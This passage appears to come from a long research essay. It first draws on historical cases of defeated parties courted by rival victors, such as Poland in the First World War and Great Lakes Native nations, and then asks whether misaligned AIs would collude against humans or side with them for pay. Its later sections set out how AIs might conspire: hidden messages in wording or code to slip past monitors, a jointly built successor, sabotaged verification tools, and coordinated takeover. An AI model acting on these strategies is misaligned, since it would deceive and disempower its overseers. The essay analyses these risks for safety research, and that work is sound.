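The partitioners fought a general war against each other in 1914, 119 years after the last partition, and both sides appealed to the Poles almost immediately. On 14 August the commander of the Russian armies, Grand Duke Nicholas, promised to reunite the Polish lands under the tsar and give them self-government. The nationalist leader Roman Dmowski welcomed this. His rival Józef Piłsudski led Polish legions on the Austrian side, because he wanted Germany and Austria-Hungary to defeat Russia first.

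Competition between Russia and the Central Powers gave the Poles less leverage than it might have, because the three empires could already draft most of the Polish men they wanted. During the war Austria-Hungary conscripted about 1.4 million Poles, Russia 1.2 million and Germany 700,000. The only large group left to compete for was the population of Russian Poland, which Germany and Austria-Hungary had occupied in 1915. The laws of war did not allow the occupiers to conscript these people to fight against Russia, but an allied Polish state could lawfully raise an army.

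Germany and Austria-Hungary therefore proclaimed a Polish kingdom on 5 November 1916. In the Act of 5 November, their governors in Warsaw and Lublin announced in the two emperors' names that the kingdom would be independent, with a constitution and its own army. It would consist of land taken from Russia. The act did not define the kingdom's borders or name a king, and neither emperor offered any of his own Polish territory. Within days, the German governor called for volunteers. Few Poles came forward, since the Germans wanted soldiers immediately and had put off almost everything they offered in return.

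Still, the act led rival powers to offer the Poles more. In March 1917, after the fall of the tsar, Russia's new government accepted the principle of an independent Poland, though it wanted a military union with Russia. France had avoided the subject for fear of offending Russia, but could now support the Poles openly. It recognised Dmowski's Polish National Committee that September and sponsored a Polish army on French soil.

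In July 1917 the Germans required the legions to swear an oath binding them to Germany's side in the war. Piłsudski had joined the war to defeat Russia, which was now in revolution, and he had come to see Germany as the greater obstacle to independence. He told his men to refuse, and most of those loyal to him did. The Germans imprisoned him and his deputy Kazimierz Sosnkowski, interned many of the soldiers, and let Austria-Hungary take back its own subjects. The oath crisis, as Poles call it, ended the partnership on which Piłsudski had relied. The Poles and Germany needed each other less as Russia weakened.

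In autumn 1917 the German and Austrian emperors handed some powers to a Polish Regency Council but kept real control. In February 1918 they promised the Chełm district, which Poles considered theirs, to a new Ukrainian state. Germany and Austria-Hungary were short of food, and they wanted Ukraine's grain more than what the Poles could offer.

The promises fell short mainly because each empire offered land that belonged to its enemy. A Russian victory would have left Warsaw under the tsar, and a German victory would have left Poznań in Germany. Full independence required Germany to defeat Russia and then, along with Austria-Hungary, to lose to the western Allies. No Polish diplomat could have arranged that, but the Poles were fairly well prepared when it happened. They had trained officers, the beginnings of an administration in Warsaw and a committee that France recognised. In November 1918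 the Regency Council gave its powers to Piłsudski and dissolved itself. At least 450,000 Polish soldiers had died, most of them in the uniforms of the empires that had partitioned their country.

### Native nations between empires

Native nations in eastern North America bargained between rival empires for more than a century. The best-known account, historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991), covers the Great Lakes region from 1650 to 1815. Many of the people there were refugees from wars with the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a league of nations based in what is now New York. The French had not conquered them. White uses "middle ground" to mean the shared customs that developed because neither the French nor their Native allies could get what they wanted by force, so each had to persuade the other.

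By the 1750s New France had only about 60,000 colonists, against more than a million in the British colonies to the south, and it could not hold the interior without warriors from its Native allies. The villages wanted guns, cloth, metal tools and someone to settle disputes among them. They called the French governor their father, which to them meant a man who gave presents and made peace, and he had to do both. When a Native man killed a Frenchman, officials often accepted gifts to "cover the dead" instead of insisting on an execution.

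British competition made this alliance more expensive for the French. British traders usually sold cheaper goods, so a chief who was unhappy with the French could credibly threaten to trade with the British instead, and the French kept some posts open at a loss to prevent this. But changing sides was dangerous. In the late 1740s the Miami leader Memeskia moved his followers to Pickawillany, in present-day Ohio, and invited British traders. In 1752 about 240 Odawa and Ojibwe fighters under Charles Langlade, the son of a French trader and an Odawa woman, destroyed the town and killed Memeskia. Although the British had welcomed his trade, they did nothing to avenge him.

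The Haudenosaunee are the closest example of a beaten party that recovered. They had fought France as allies of the English, who gave them little help. By an English count, the number of their warriors fell from 2,550 in 1689 to 1,230 in 1698. In the summer of 1701 they made peace with France and its Native allies at Montreal, and renewed their friendship with the English at Albany. They then stayed mostly neutral for about half a century, while both empires sent them presents and envoys. Their land lay between French and English colonies, so each empire had to worry that they might join the other.

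Later historians have argued that White makes some of these nations look too dependent on Europeans. Kathleen DuVal's *The Native Ground* (2006) shows the Quapaws and Osages of the Arkansas Valley setting the terms on which Europeans could live and trade there. Michael McDonnell's *Masters of Empire* (2015) describes the Odawa at the Straits of Mackinac drawing the French into wars for Odawa purposes. On this view, Native nations' leverage came chiefly from controlling places and routes, and the rivalry between empires added to it.

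The rivalry between Britain and France around the Great Lakes ended in 1763, when France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi, except for New Orleans. The British commander Jeffery Amherst had already cut back presents and gunpowder for Native nations, since he no longer had to compete with France for their support. A coalition that included the Odawa leader Pontiac responded by capturing eight British forts. Defeating it would have been expensive, so the British restored the presents and banned settlement west of the Appalachians by royal proclamation. Native nations could therefore still win concessions from Britain without a rival empire to turn to.

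These concessions were difficult to enforce. Settlers crossed the mountains anyway, and in 1768 Britain bought a large area south of the Ohio River from a favoured ally, the Haudenosaunee, although the Shawnees and other nations used and claimed it. Britain found this easier than dealing with the nations that would lose the land.

In 1775 Britain and its rebellious colonies again sought Native allies, or at least Native neutrality. The Haudenosaunee split, with most Oneidas supporting the Americans and most Mohawks and Senecas supporting Britain. In the 1783 peace treaty, Britain gave the United States the land south of the Great Lakes without mentioning Britain's Native allies, many of whom had not been defeated. But Britain kept several forts there, including Detroit, and continued to supply nearby Native nations.

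With this help a confederacy of nations destroyed an American army in November 1791, killing more than 600 soldiers. In 1793 American negotiators offered money and some territorial concessions. The confederacy insisted on the Ohio River as the border and suggested that the United States give the money to its settlers so that they would leave. The confederacy was counting partly on British support. But when its warriors retreated to a nearby British fort after losing the Battle of Fallen Timbers the next year, the garrison shut the gates on them. Britain was negotiating with the United States at the time and did not want another war. It gave up the forts in 1796.

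The pattern repeated in the War of 1812. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh fought beside the British and died in 1813 while covering their retreat. At the peace talks, Britain first demanded a Native territory between the United States and Canada, then dropped the demand. The final treaty promised Native nations the rights and lands they had held in 1811, but Britain did not enforce that promise. After 1815, Britain never again needed Native allies for a war against the United States. Spain, which had supplied southern nations such as the Creeks, left Florida in 1821. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, and the government forced most of the remaining southern nations west of the Mississippi.

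In *From Borderlands to Borders* (1999), Jeremy Adelman and Stephen Aron argue that Native peoples had room to bargain as long as empires disputed their borders, and lost it once the borders were settled. John Wunder and Pekka Hämäläinen objected that this makes Native power a by-product of European rivalry. Pontiac's war supports their objection for the 1760s. By 1815, however, the population balance had shifted so far against Native nations that they could no longer do enough damage in a war to deter the United States, and an outside ally mattered far more.

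### What separated recovery from failure

The table compares these four cases with the three from earlier sections. The count for the Great Lakes nations starts in 1763, when they lost their French ally.

| Loser | Years from defeat to courtship | Assets kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 9 | Citizen army, but no port walls and few ships | Independence, new walls, part of its old influence |
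| France | Under 1 | Army, territory, new king | Seat among the great powers, but no land |
| West Germany | 5 | Industry, skilled people, location | Sovereignty, debt relief and NATO membership |
| Japan | About 5 | Industry, bases, power to consent | Independence, with Okinawa under American rule |
| Ottomans | Never courted | Large army near the frontier | Adrianople retaken within four months of its fall |
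| Poland | 119 (11 to Napoleon's first approach) | People and national identity, but no state | Promises, then independence when all three empires collapsed |
| Great Lakes nations | 12 | Warriors, land, knowledge of the country | Repeated alliances, then loss of most land |

Being courted early clearly helped the defeated, but it was not enough. Britain and the Americans approached the Great Lakes nations after 12 years, not much later than Thebes approached Athens. Military strength does not explain the results well either. West Germany had no army when its recovery began, while the Native confederacy of 1791 won one of the most complete Native victories ever over the United States.

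It mattered more whether the stronger side could use the loser's assets without its consent. Thebes could not draft Athenians, and the Americans wanted Japan to invite them to keep their bases there. But the three empires could draft Poles, so they had to make offers only to the few they couldn't draft.

Losers also did much better when their partner needed them for a long time. The United States needed West Germany and Japan for decades because its rivalry with the Soviet Union continued. Britain needed Native allies during wars and repeatedly abandoned them when it made peace. A loser whose partner needs it only for a while should try to turn temporary help into something it can keep without that partner. Athens got walls and the Ottomans got a city they could garrison themselves, while the Great Lakes nations got treaty articles that they relied on Britain to enforce.

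Seven cases cannot prove any of this, partly because they differ in many ways. Another nation with the same assets might have failed where Athens succeeded.

### Famous recoveries and forgotten defeats

Famous recoveries are over-represented in any list like this one. Historians write much more about Talleyrand at Vienna than about defeated states that nobody courted. Some losers disappeared and left no government to preserve their records. To estimate a defeated party's chances of recovering, we would need a list of all losers, including those whose conquerors stayed united.

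The political scientists Phillips and Wolford (2021) provide part of such a list in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*. They report that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later fought each other. This is about 46 percent, so serious splits are common, but it is only an upper limit on how many losers could profit from a war among their victors. If, to use invented figures, half of those splits had come while the loser still had something to offer, and half of the losers in that position had made lasting gains, the loser would have recovered in only about one case in nine. The count also leaves out quarrels that stopped short of war, like the one that helped France in January 1815.

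The same study shows that when power shifts among the victors, they become more likely to fight one another, but only if the defeated side is not too powerful. A strong loser that wants revenge gives the victors a reason to stay together. A defeated party therefore does best if it is strong enough to be useful to one victor but not so strong that it frightens them all.

Research on the disappearance of states is less encouraging. According to Kinstler (2026), in *איך מדינות מתות* (Hebrew for "How States Die"), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that 66 of the 207 states in her data for 1816 to 2000 had died, most of them violently. This standard record omits Native nations, including many that bargained between empires and lost. Fazal notes that state death would appear much more frequent in North America and Australia if they were included.

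Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, and neither can credibly commit to leaving it alone. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), which also includes groups without international recognition, strongly supports this finding. It rejects the alternative explanation that territorial disputes cause both buffer status and state death, and also finds that buffer states are more likely to lose wars.

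Most buffer states in these studies had not recently lost a war to both neighbours, so the finding does not apply directly to a defeated party. But it shows that when a third party could tip the balance, a rival may seize it instead of bargaining with it. Bargaining is more likely if the rival wants something it can't take by force, such as Japan's consent to bases, or if conquest would do the rival more harm than good.

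Fazal also finds that conquest and occupation almost stopped eliminating states after 1945. West Germany and Japan recovered in this unusually safe period, so Poland and the Native nations are better guides to how victors behave when nothing restrains them from absorbing the loser.

The dissertation *From conflict to cooperation* comes closer to the question of courtship, because it uses data on disputes, wars and alliances to examine former enemies that became allies. It finds that settlements imposed by one side tend to lead to more stable alliances, but that negotiated settlements are better at preventing former enemies that ally from fighting again. The first result fits West Germany and Japan, whose occupiers had shaped their new governments, but an alliance can be stable because the weaker member cannot leave. None of these studies measures how often a victor asked a defeated party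 for help, or how often that party was better off ten years later.

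## The case that rival AIs would court humans

People who expect some AIs to side with humans start from the premise that AI systems with different goals would compete for the same computers, energy and land. A misaligned AI that helped overthrow humans would still have to share power with the other systems or fight them, and they might be more dangerous to it than humans were.

Successive generations of AI can be rivals too. Redwood Research considers an early misaligned AI that is too weak to take over and expects to be replaced by a more capable model. The early AI can benefit from a later takeover only if its successor wins and is willing to promote its goals. The successor might share those goals by chance, but this is unlikely if training produces goals more or less at random. It might reward the early AI for past help, but the two cannot negotiate because the successor does not exist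 yet. The early AI could also try to shape its successor's goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and its own developers had already failed at the same task while working openly. Humans already exist and can negotiate with the early AI directly.

Humans might create such rivalries on purpose. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an undated proposal, suggests training each generation of AIs differently so that, if two generations turn out misaligned, they want different things. An AI would then gain less from a successor's takeover. According to the proposal, this may not be cheap or even possible, because the task an AI learns might determine its goals however developers vary the training.

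### One faction that exposes the others

The AI researcher Tom Davidson made the best-known version of the argument in July 2025, in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo 2025). One version of the *AI 2027* scenario ends with misaligned AI systems controlling the world and killing everyone. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, had commented that several misaligned superintelligences would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans.

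A single AI faction that sides with humans can expose a conspiracy among all of them. If ten factions each had an independent 10 percent chance of informing, the chance that at least one would do so would be 65 percent. With two factions, it would be 19 percent. The chances may not be independent, however, because systems trained by similar methods on similar data could all stay silent for the same reasons.

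Humans would also have to believe the informer. Davidson thought there might be strong evidence that people could understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself off its developer's computers, or experiments showing that it knew an answer and hid it. But he accepted that conspirators might foresee this and choose plans too complicated for an informer to explain.

Humans can make explicit offers, while AIs under supervision might have to rely on hidden signals. Davidson agreed with Finnveden that the AIs would probably find some way to communicate. He thought this would at best let them communicate with each other as well as they could with humans, so neither side would have an advantage.

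Davidson thought humans had an advantage in credibility. They can promise payment through legal institutions that they are committed to upholding anyway. The conspirators cannot use those institutions, and because they plan to lie and break the law to seize power, each has reason to doubt the others. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning, and to countries where one coup follows another.

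The model of Acemoglu and his colleagues makes this point more precise. Suppose two AI factions have strengths of 90 and 80, humans have 30, and nobody can make a binding promise. The two factions could easily remove the humans, but the weaker one would then be alone with a stronger partner, so it refuses and all three survive. This works only if humans have more than 10 units of strength, the gap between the two factions.

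Another commenter, GideonF, suggested a deal in which an AI with two rivals could use humanity's resources to defeat them and keep 80 percent of everything it could ever reach, instead of the third it would get by conspiring with them. If both alliances were equally likely to win, the AI would do better siding with humans as long as it thought they were at least 42 percent likely to keep their word, even if it trusted the other AIs completely. Finnveden doubted that humans would credibly offer so much. Thane Ruthenis, who wrote *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, replied that humans could not enforce such a deal.

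Davidson was not very confident himself. He conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to pursue useful deals, while humans might not. He also conceded that AIs might have ways of binding themselves that humans would not notice or would refuse to use. His main answer to doubts about human competence was that only a few people need to agree to pay.

### Why some AIs would be cheap to win over

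An AI has diminishing returns to resources if each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before. For example, an AI that wants to keep a few copies of itself running forever has little use for a second galaxy.

Suppose an AI could join a takeover that has a 50 percent chance of success. It would get half of all future resources if the takeover succeeded and nothing if it failed. It could instead help humans, who would then certainly win, and it thinks they are 80 percent likely to give it what they promised. The table compares an AI that is easily satisfied with one that values resources in proportion to their amount. Both value owning everything at 100.

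| | Easily satisfied AI | AI with proportional wants |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 0.1 percent of all resources | 90 | 0.1 |
| Value of half of all resources | 99 | 50 |
| Expected value of joining the takeover | 49.5 | 25 |
| Expected value of a human offer of 0.1 percent | 72 | 0.08 |
| Offer needed to win it over | Less than 0.1 percent | More than 31 percent |

Humans could win over the first AI with less than a thousandth of future resources, but would have to give the second almost a third. According to a comment on the Redwood essay, the case for deals is extremely strong if there is a real chance of meeting AIs of the first kind, because they would accept such a small share.

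Redwood gives several examples of what such AIs might want, including their own well-being and near-term causes such as animal welfare. Others might want matter arranged in a particular way but not care much about the amount. An AI that values resources in proportion to how much it gets can also be won over with a small offer if its prospects are poor. If it has only a 1 percent chance of taking everything and thinks humans are 80 percent likely to keep their word, an offer of just over 1.25 percent of everything is enough.

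But if 0.1 percent of the future satisfies an AI, a rival AI can promise it that share as easily as humans can, so the small size of the share does not by itself favour humans. The AI's choice then depends on whose promise it believes and who it thinks will win.

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs* sets out this choice as an inequality. With somewhat simpler notation, the AI helps humans if

V × p + (V − T) × d > R × (1 − p)

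Suppose humans and rival AIs both want a particular AI's help. The humans' payment is worth 60 to that AI, and a takeover is worth 20 to it even if the winners pay it nothing. Its help would raise the humans' chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If humans have a 70 percent chance of winning without it, the rivals must promise an extra reward worth more than 147, paid if they win with its help, to outbid the humans. If that chance is only 30 percent, a reward worth 29 is enough. Humans can therefore improve their offer without paying more by showing the AI that their defences work.

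According to the proposal, if an AI can choose between helping humans and helping another AI, the two would compete for its help, but two things would limit what they offer. If the AI's help would raise humans' chance of winning by 1 percentage point, they should offer no more than 1 percent of the future for it. And if the AI asks too much of both sides, they can settle with each other, as the two rivals in Simmel's market could.

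### What humans would offer, and who would guarantee it

Proposals for paying misaligned AIs differ mainly in how long the AI has to wait and whom it has to trust. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* proposes two rewards: a large one for cooperation, which humans would pay much later, and a small, quick one for admitting to being misaligned. The quick reward is a kind of amnesty and might be worth tens of thousands of dollars or more. The AI could not spend this money freely, because it might use the money for a takeover.

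An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot sue a company that breaks a contract. Redwood's proposed solution is for the company to donate money to a foundation whose trustees have to represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until society is stable and people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026), by Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon. In one of her examples, only the AI does its part soon. An AI that its developer has withdrawn from use reveals where its copies secretly colluded to sabotage safety research, and in return humans promise it resources to spend after superintelligent AI has arrived. Humans can check such a confession at once, but a promise never to attempt a takeover is much harder to check,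 so it is worth less to them. This helps Davidson's argument, since evidence against other AIs is probably among the easiest things for an informer to sell.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, goes further and proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They expect this to promote peace, as trade can between countries. Humans and AIs would make many small exchanges over a long period, and both would lose more from a war than they could gain.

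| Proposal | What the AI gets | Who guarantees it | When payment falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Let's compensate misaligned AIs*, for cooperation | A very large amount of whatever it wants | Developers, through public promises and a reserved fund | Once humans have solved alignment and are far richer |
| The same, for admitting misalignment | Computing time in a secure setting, or money for a cause it favours | The developer | Almost immediately |
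| Redwood Research | A donation set aside for its interests | A foundation's trustees | Partly as humans confirm its cooperation, mostly once society is stable |
| *A taxonomy of barriers* | Different payments for AIs with different wants | Developers, researchers or private funders | Preferably soon after humans check the result |
| *AI Rights for Human Safety* | Rights to contract, own property and sue | Courts | With each transaction |

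All these proposals assume that an AI wants something. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal requires one party to want something and the other to know it, so people who discuss deals with AI find it hard not to treat it as a person. Pan requires less. In her view, humans can trade with an AI if it behaves better when offered a deal and responds to whether they keep their promises, even if its goals are not consistent in every setting.

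A promise to pay AIs long after they have helped is the hardest kind to believe. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* acknowledges that humans who have won might no longer want to spend resources on the strange goals of the AIs that helped them. It argues that they would be morally obliged to pay, that payment would take only a small share of a very rich civilisation's resources, and that many of the people who made the promise could still be alive. Reliably paying the small, quick rewards would also give later AIs evidence that humans keep their word.

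The AI has other reasons for caution. Redwood notes that the AI takes the greater risk by negotiating, because humans may learn that it is misaligned, while it will by default forget the conversation. Developers also sometimes train models to believe invented facts, so an AI that reads about a generous foundation cannot be sure that the foundation exists.

Pan adds that the people making the offer may not own what they are offering. A safety researcher cannot promise a share of the distant future, and even all the people now alive have no clear way to bind later generations. Davidson's point that only a few people need to agree holds for money or computing time, but he accepted that a large fraction of the stars would be much harder to offer credibly. Pan sees a less than 80 percent chance that there will be a large and clearly recognisable range of terms acceptable to both sides.

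### Partly aligned AIs as natural allies

Some AIs might help humans without getting anything in return because they already care about them somewhat. A reply under *A Common-Sense Case* accuses Ruthenis of attacking a weak version of the optimists' argument by assuming that every AI is completely misaligned. The commenter expects partly aligned AIs to form a coalition around human interests, the one thing their goals share. The fully misaligned AIs might then form an opposing coalition, but only out of necessity, because their goals conflict.

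The commenter compares this to the Second World War. The Allies could unite around democracy, which the commenter sees as partially aligning governments with their citizens. Germany and Japan had little in common except their enemies, and would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won.

The Soviet Union weakens the comparison, because it was not a democracy and did much of the fighting against Germany. A common enemy held the Allies together at least as much as common values did, and they split after the war. Britain and France also ruled colonies whose people had little say in their own government, so a coalition that forms around a good principle may apply it unevenly. The analogy still supports the more modest claim that a coalition of very imperfect members can defeat something worse.

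The commenter also disputed Ruthenis's picture of colonial powers cooperating against the people they colonised. Those powers often fought each other, and local peoples chose sides. The Cherokees, for example, fared much better than the Pequots or Susquehannocks, which the commenter attributed partly to their choice of allies. Ruthenis conceded that he had not addressed the strongest argument of this kind, but asked how often playing both sides had left colonised people better off.

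In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related case for having many powerful AIs instead of one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will probably be on humanity's side. Even if most are misaligned, humans might keep some influence by joining a larger coalition, as small states do. This reasoning also depends on AIs turning out differently from one another. If all of them share the same flaw, a large population is no safer than one system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that long wars between AIs could kill humans as bystanders.

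### After humans lose courts, property and force

Almost all of these arguments are about humans who can still pay an AI, protect it or shut down its rivals. An informer needs to report to somebody who can act on the information. After a takeover, an AI that wanted to harm a rival would do better to report it to a third AI than to disempowered humans.

Legal guarantees would mostly fail as well, since the AIs running the economy would decide what a foundation's money was worth. Existing debts may be an exception. Redwood points out that an AI to which humans have promised a later payment has a stake in a future that humans control. After a takeover, it would have a reason to want humans back in power, like a creditor of an overthrown government. But the new rulers might buy it off, and if it were an early model, it might be too weak to help or no longer running.

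Property rights might last longer if AIs had come to depend on them in dealings with one another, because taking everything from humans could make other owners nervous. But AIs could apply the law only among themselves, much as Britain ignored the Shawnees' claims when it bought land from the Haudenosaunee.

Davidson's comparison with revolutionaries might fit even better after a takeover, when the AIs no longer have a common enemy. But it predicts only that the victors will quarrel, not that either side will need humans. In the earlier example, the weaker faction protected humans because their 30 units helped it balance the stronger one. If the takeover leaves humans with 2 units, they and the weaker faction have a combined 82 against the stronger faction's 90, so human help no longer saves the weaker faction.

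The argument from diminishing returns still works, but with the roles reversed, because humans would now be the side that could be satisfied with little. Suppose that human help would raise a faction's chance of defeating its rival from 50 to 51 percent. Even a faction that values each additional unit of resources equally would gain by promising humans up to almost 2 percent of all resources if it wins. If those resources include other planets and stars, a small fraction of that share could keep everyone alive in comfort.

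So the size of a faction's offer would not be the obstacle. Humans would still need some way to add that one percentage point, and a reason to believe the faction would keep its promise. They could not punish a victorious faction for breaking it, just as the Great Lakes nations could not make Britain enforce its treaties. Humans would do better to get something lasting in advance, like Athens's walls. The faction might refuse, since whatever made humans safe from it could also make them useful to its rival.

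Help from partly aligned AIs depends least on what humans still own. Such an AI might protect people after a takeover for the same reason it did before, if it still had enough power. Humans might then live well, but like other losers spared by the victors, they would have little influence.

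## The case that rival AIs would settle without humans

Thane Ruthenis thinks that AIs with conflicting goals would still ally against humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* starts with several AIs of roughly equal ability, either because no company has a clear lead or because one company has built several to watch each other. A company that builds several hopes that an AI has no reason to hide a rival's misconduct when it doesn't share the rival's goals. Ruthenis replies that, even without loyalty, the AIs would have a reason if they could get better terms from each other than any of them could get from humans. They might reach such terms by reasoning alike, by building a joint successor, or by negotiating faster than humans can.

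### Reasoning alike

An AI with a given goal has some best action in any situation, and better reasoners find it more often. Ruthenis therefore expects AIs to reason more and more alike as they improve, until each can predict the others from what it would do itself. Similarly, two criminals who know each other well enough can invent the same alibi even when the police question them separately. A third suspect who knows them less well tells a different story and gets caught, although the other two never meant to harm him. Humans would be in the third suspect's position, because they can't reproduce the AIs' reasoning.

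Suppose two AIs must each choose, without talking, whether to conspire against humans or inform on the other. The table shows what the first AI gets.

| First AI's choice | Other AI conspires | Other AI informs |
|---|---|---|
| Conspire | 50 | 0 |
| Inform | 60 | 10 |

If the first AI treats the other's choice as fixed, it should inform, because it gets 60 instead of 50 if the other conspires and 10 instead of 0 if the other informs. But if the two reason alike, its own choice is evidence about the other's. Conspiring is then better if the first AI thinks the chance that they will choose alike is above 60 percent. Humans could raise the reward for informing alone from 60 to 90, but this would raise the threshold only to 69 percent.

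An AI might also pretend to join the conspiracy while planning to betray its partners later. Ruthenis argues that this would fail because any AI clever enough to think of it would have to expect the same plan from the others. They would all see that nobody could cooperate on those terms, and would drop the plan.

The argument works best when the AIs are in identical positions, as in the table. If one has a strength of 90 and the other 80, they may reason the same way and still want different divisions of the gains. They would have to guess the same division without discussing it, which is harder than guessing whether to conspire.

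Training is a more ordinary source of similarity. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of AI companies would use similar methods and data, and that training models on each other's output has already made them act alike. This similarity would help AIs predict each other even if they didn't converge on perfect reasoning. Similar training might also give them similar goals, which would leave humans fewer rivalries to exploit.

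### A joint successor

If AIs became good enough at designing other AIs, each could state its own goals exactly, and together they could build a new AI whose goals are a weighted sum of theirs. Each would check the design and then hand over everything it controls to the new AI. Humans could not join, because in Ruthenis's scenario they still can't state their values exactly or tell whether a given AI shares them. One of the AIs could teach them how, but that would only add another party to share the gains with.

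Such a merger would be worse for humans than an ordinary alliance, because victors that have merged into one system can't fall out.

The agreement is hard to write. Suppose that two AIs each value resources in proportion to their amount, and that the successor gives their goals weights of 53 and 47. Each unit of resources then adds more to the weighted sum when spent on the first goal, so the successor spends everything on that goal and the second AI gets nothing. The AIs could avoid this by specifying shares of resources instead of weights. But they would still have to agree on the shares, and one might grow stronger before the handover and ask for more.

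Timing is a bigger difficulty. Ruthenis accepts that the AIs could not build the successor while humans were still supervising them. During the takeover, each AI would have to rely on the others' promise to build it afterwards, and the strongest might no longer see the need.

One of the AIs could also sabotage the successor. Ruthenis responds in a footnote that humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as international treaties, and that cryptography might provide a way to approve the new AI only if it has the agreed goals. The temptation to sabotage depends on what the AIs want. Suppose two AIs have agreed to split all resources equally, but one could hide a flaw in the successor that would give it everything, or nothing if the other AI found the flaw. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would try this if it thought its chance of success was above 50 percent.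 The easily satisfied AI in the previous section valued half of all resources at 99 and everything at 100, so it would need a chance above 99 percent. The AIs that humans could win over with the smallest offers could therefore also trust each other most easily.

### The tribe between two colonizers

Ruthenis regards the first two mechanisms as likely but not necessary for the argument. The third, more familiar mechanism is that powerful parties can talk to one another more often and more precisely than to the weak. Each extra round of negotiation gives them another chance to protect their own interests, so the outcome increasingly favours those who were present. Ruthenis sees the same pattern in oligarchs who fear one another but still exploit the same population.

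In one illustrative story, two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe knows where the resources are and offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The nation takes the offer seriously. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its rival many times to argue about territory and trade, and it hints at the tribe's offer to win a point. The rival becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the offer less valuable. Eventually the rival learns of the whole scheme and makes a better offer than the tribe could, and the two nations divide the territory.

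The nation that received the tribe's offer uses it to get more from its rival, but the tribe gets none of the benefit. A third party can get at most what the rivals would lose by making peace, so if fast negotiation reduces that loss to almost nothing, the third party can gain very little.

The story depends on the two nations having something to negotiate about. If they were at war, they would meet less and the tribe's knowledge would be worth more, as Native nations found when Britain and France fought over North America. But AIs might keep talking even during a conflict, and humans could offer them far less than they could offer each other. Ruthenis imagines an AI weighing two extra paperclips from humans against one more star system from a rival.

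While humans are still in charge, they could try to stop the AIs from talking to each other. Ruthenis expects the AIs to get around this with hidden messages, such as slightly odd wording or programming habits that only another superintelligence would notice. Humans could reward one AI for reporting such messages, but the first one it read might persuade it to join the conspiracy.

One commenter objected that well-built software would give an AI little chance to conspire. The AI would answer short, unrelated requests and forget each one, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. Developers who let AI agents work for days with access to earlier notes have given up much of this protection. After a takeover, humans would have no say over how the AIs run, so they could not impose these limits.

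### Finnveden's exchange with Davidson

Lukas Finnveden, whose comment prompted Davidson's argument for deals with AIs, favours offering such deals. But he doubts offers would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that are far smarter than humans, widely deployed and hungry for resources.

Finnveden first objected that such AIs would probably find some way to communicate. Davidson replied that this would only put them level with humans, but that doesn't address Ruthenis's point about speed, since two AIs might exchange thousands of proposals in the time a human takes to read one.

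Finnveden also doubted that humans would offer enough. Even if a credible offer of a large share of all future resources would prevent a takeover, he thought it less than 50 percent likely that humans would make one, because he expected them to neglect many other useful precautions. He added that giving away so much would be a serious loss. He anticipated the objection that AIs would bungle their deals as well, and replied that developers would keep making AIs smarter until they stopped making such mistakes, which Davidson conceded.

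The third objection was that humans might be unable to tell which faction was honest. Davidson asked whether they could use debate, a technique in which AIs argue opposing sides and a human judges. Finnveden expected debate to fail for two known reasons. An AI may know things no human can check, and it may build an argument too long and complicated for anyone to find the mistake. That would leave only the simple evidence Davidson had hoped for, such as records of an attempted escape.

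Ruthenis objected similarly to the idea that humans could ask an AI for tools to verify its promises. Such tools would contain hidden flaws, even if they came with mathematical proofs, because the AI could exploit mistakes in the software that checks proofs or in the way people understand them. A rival AI would have good reason to expose the flaws, but only if it had not already settled with the first. Humans would then have to decide which AI to believe, which brings back Finnveden's third objection.

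Davidson mainly argued that conspirators who plan to break the law can't trust one another's promises. Finnveden answered that the AIs wouldn't need to if they arranged the takeover so that each kept some bargaining power afterwards, perhaps by controlling weapons or factories that the others needed. He said a coordinated takeover would seem meaningfully less likely to him if somebody showed that such an arrangement was very difficult.

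Davidson replied that humans could use the same method and could also rely on legal institutions, although he agreed that AIs would be more willing to set up such arrangements. Finnveden thought that humans would probably need a government's support, because a few individuals could hardly give an AI legal rights that others would not reverse, or weapons to punish a broken promise. They might be able to give it a large bitcoin wallet, which could be enough if its wants were modest.

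Finnveden's arrangement is less hopeless for disempowered humans than a merged successor. AIs that trust nobody will want to stay close to equal in strength, so that none can overpower the others. If two AIs had strengths of 100 and 98, a human contribution of 3 would make the weaker one the stronger. The AIs could foresee this, and they might agree not to use human help or make sure that humans have nothing left to contribute.

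### Whether better communication helps betrayal

Fast, private communication is as useful for plotting against an ally as for reaching an agreement with it. If five AIs share power, any three can secretly agree to remove the other two. The model by Acemoglu and his colleagues suggests that they will do so unless one of the three fears being removed next.

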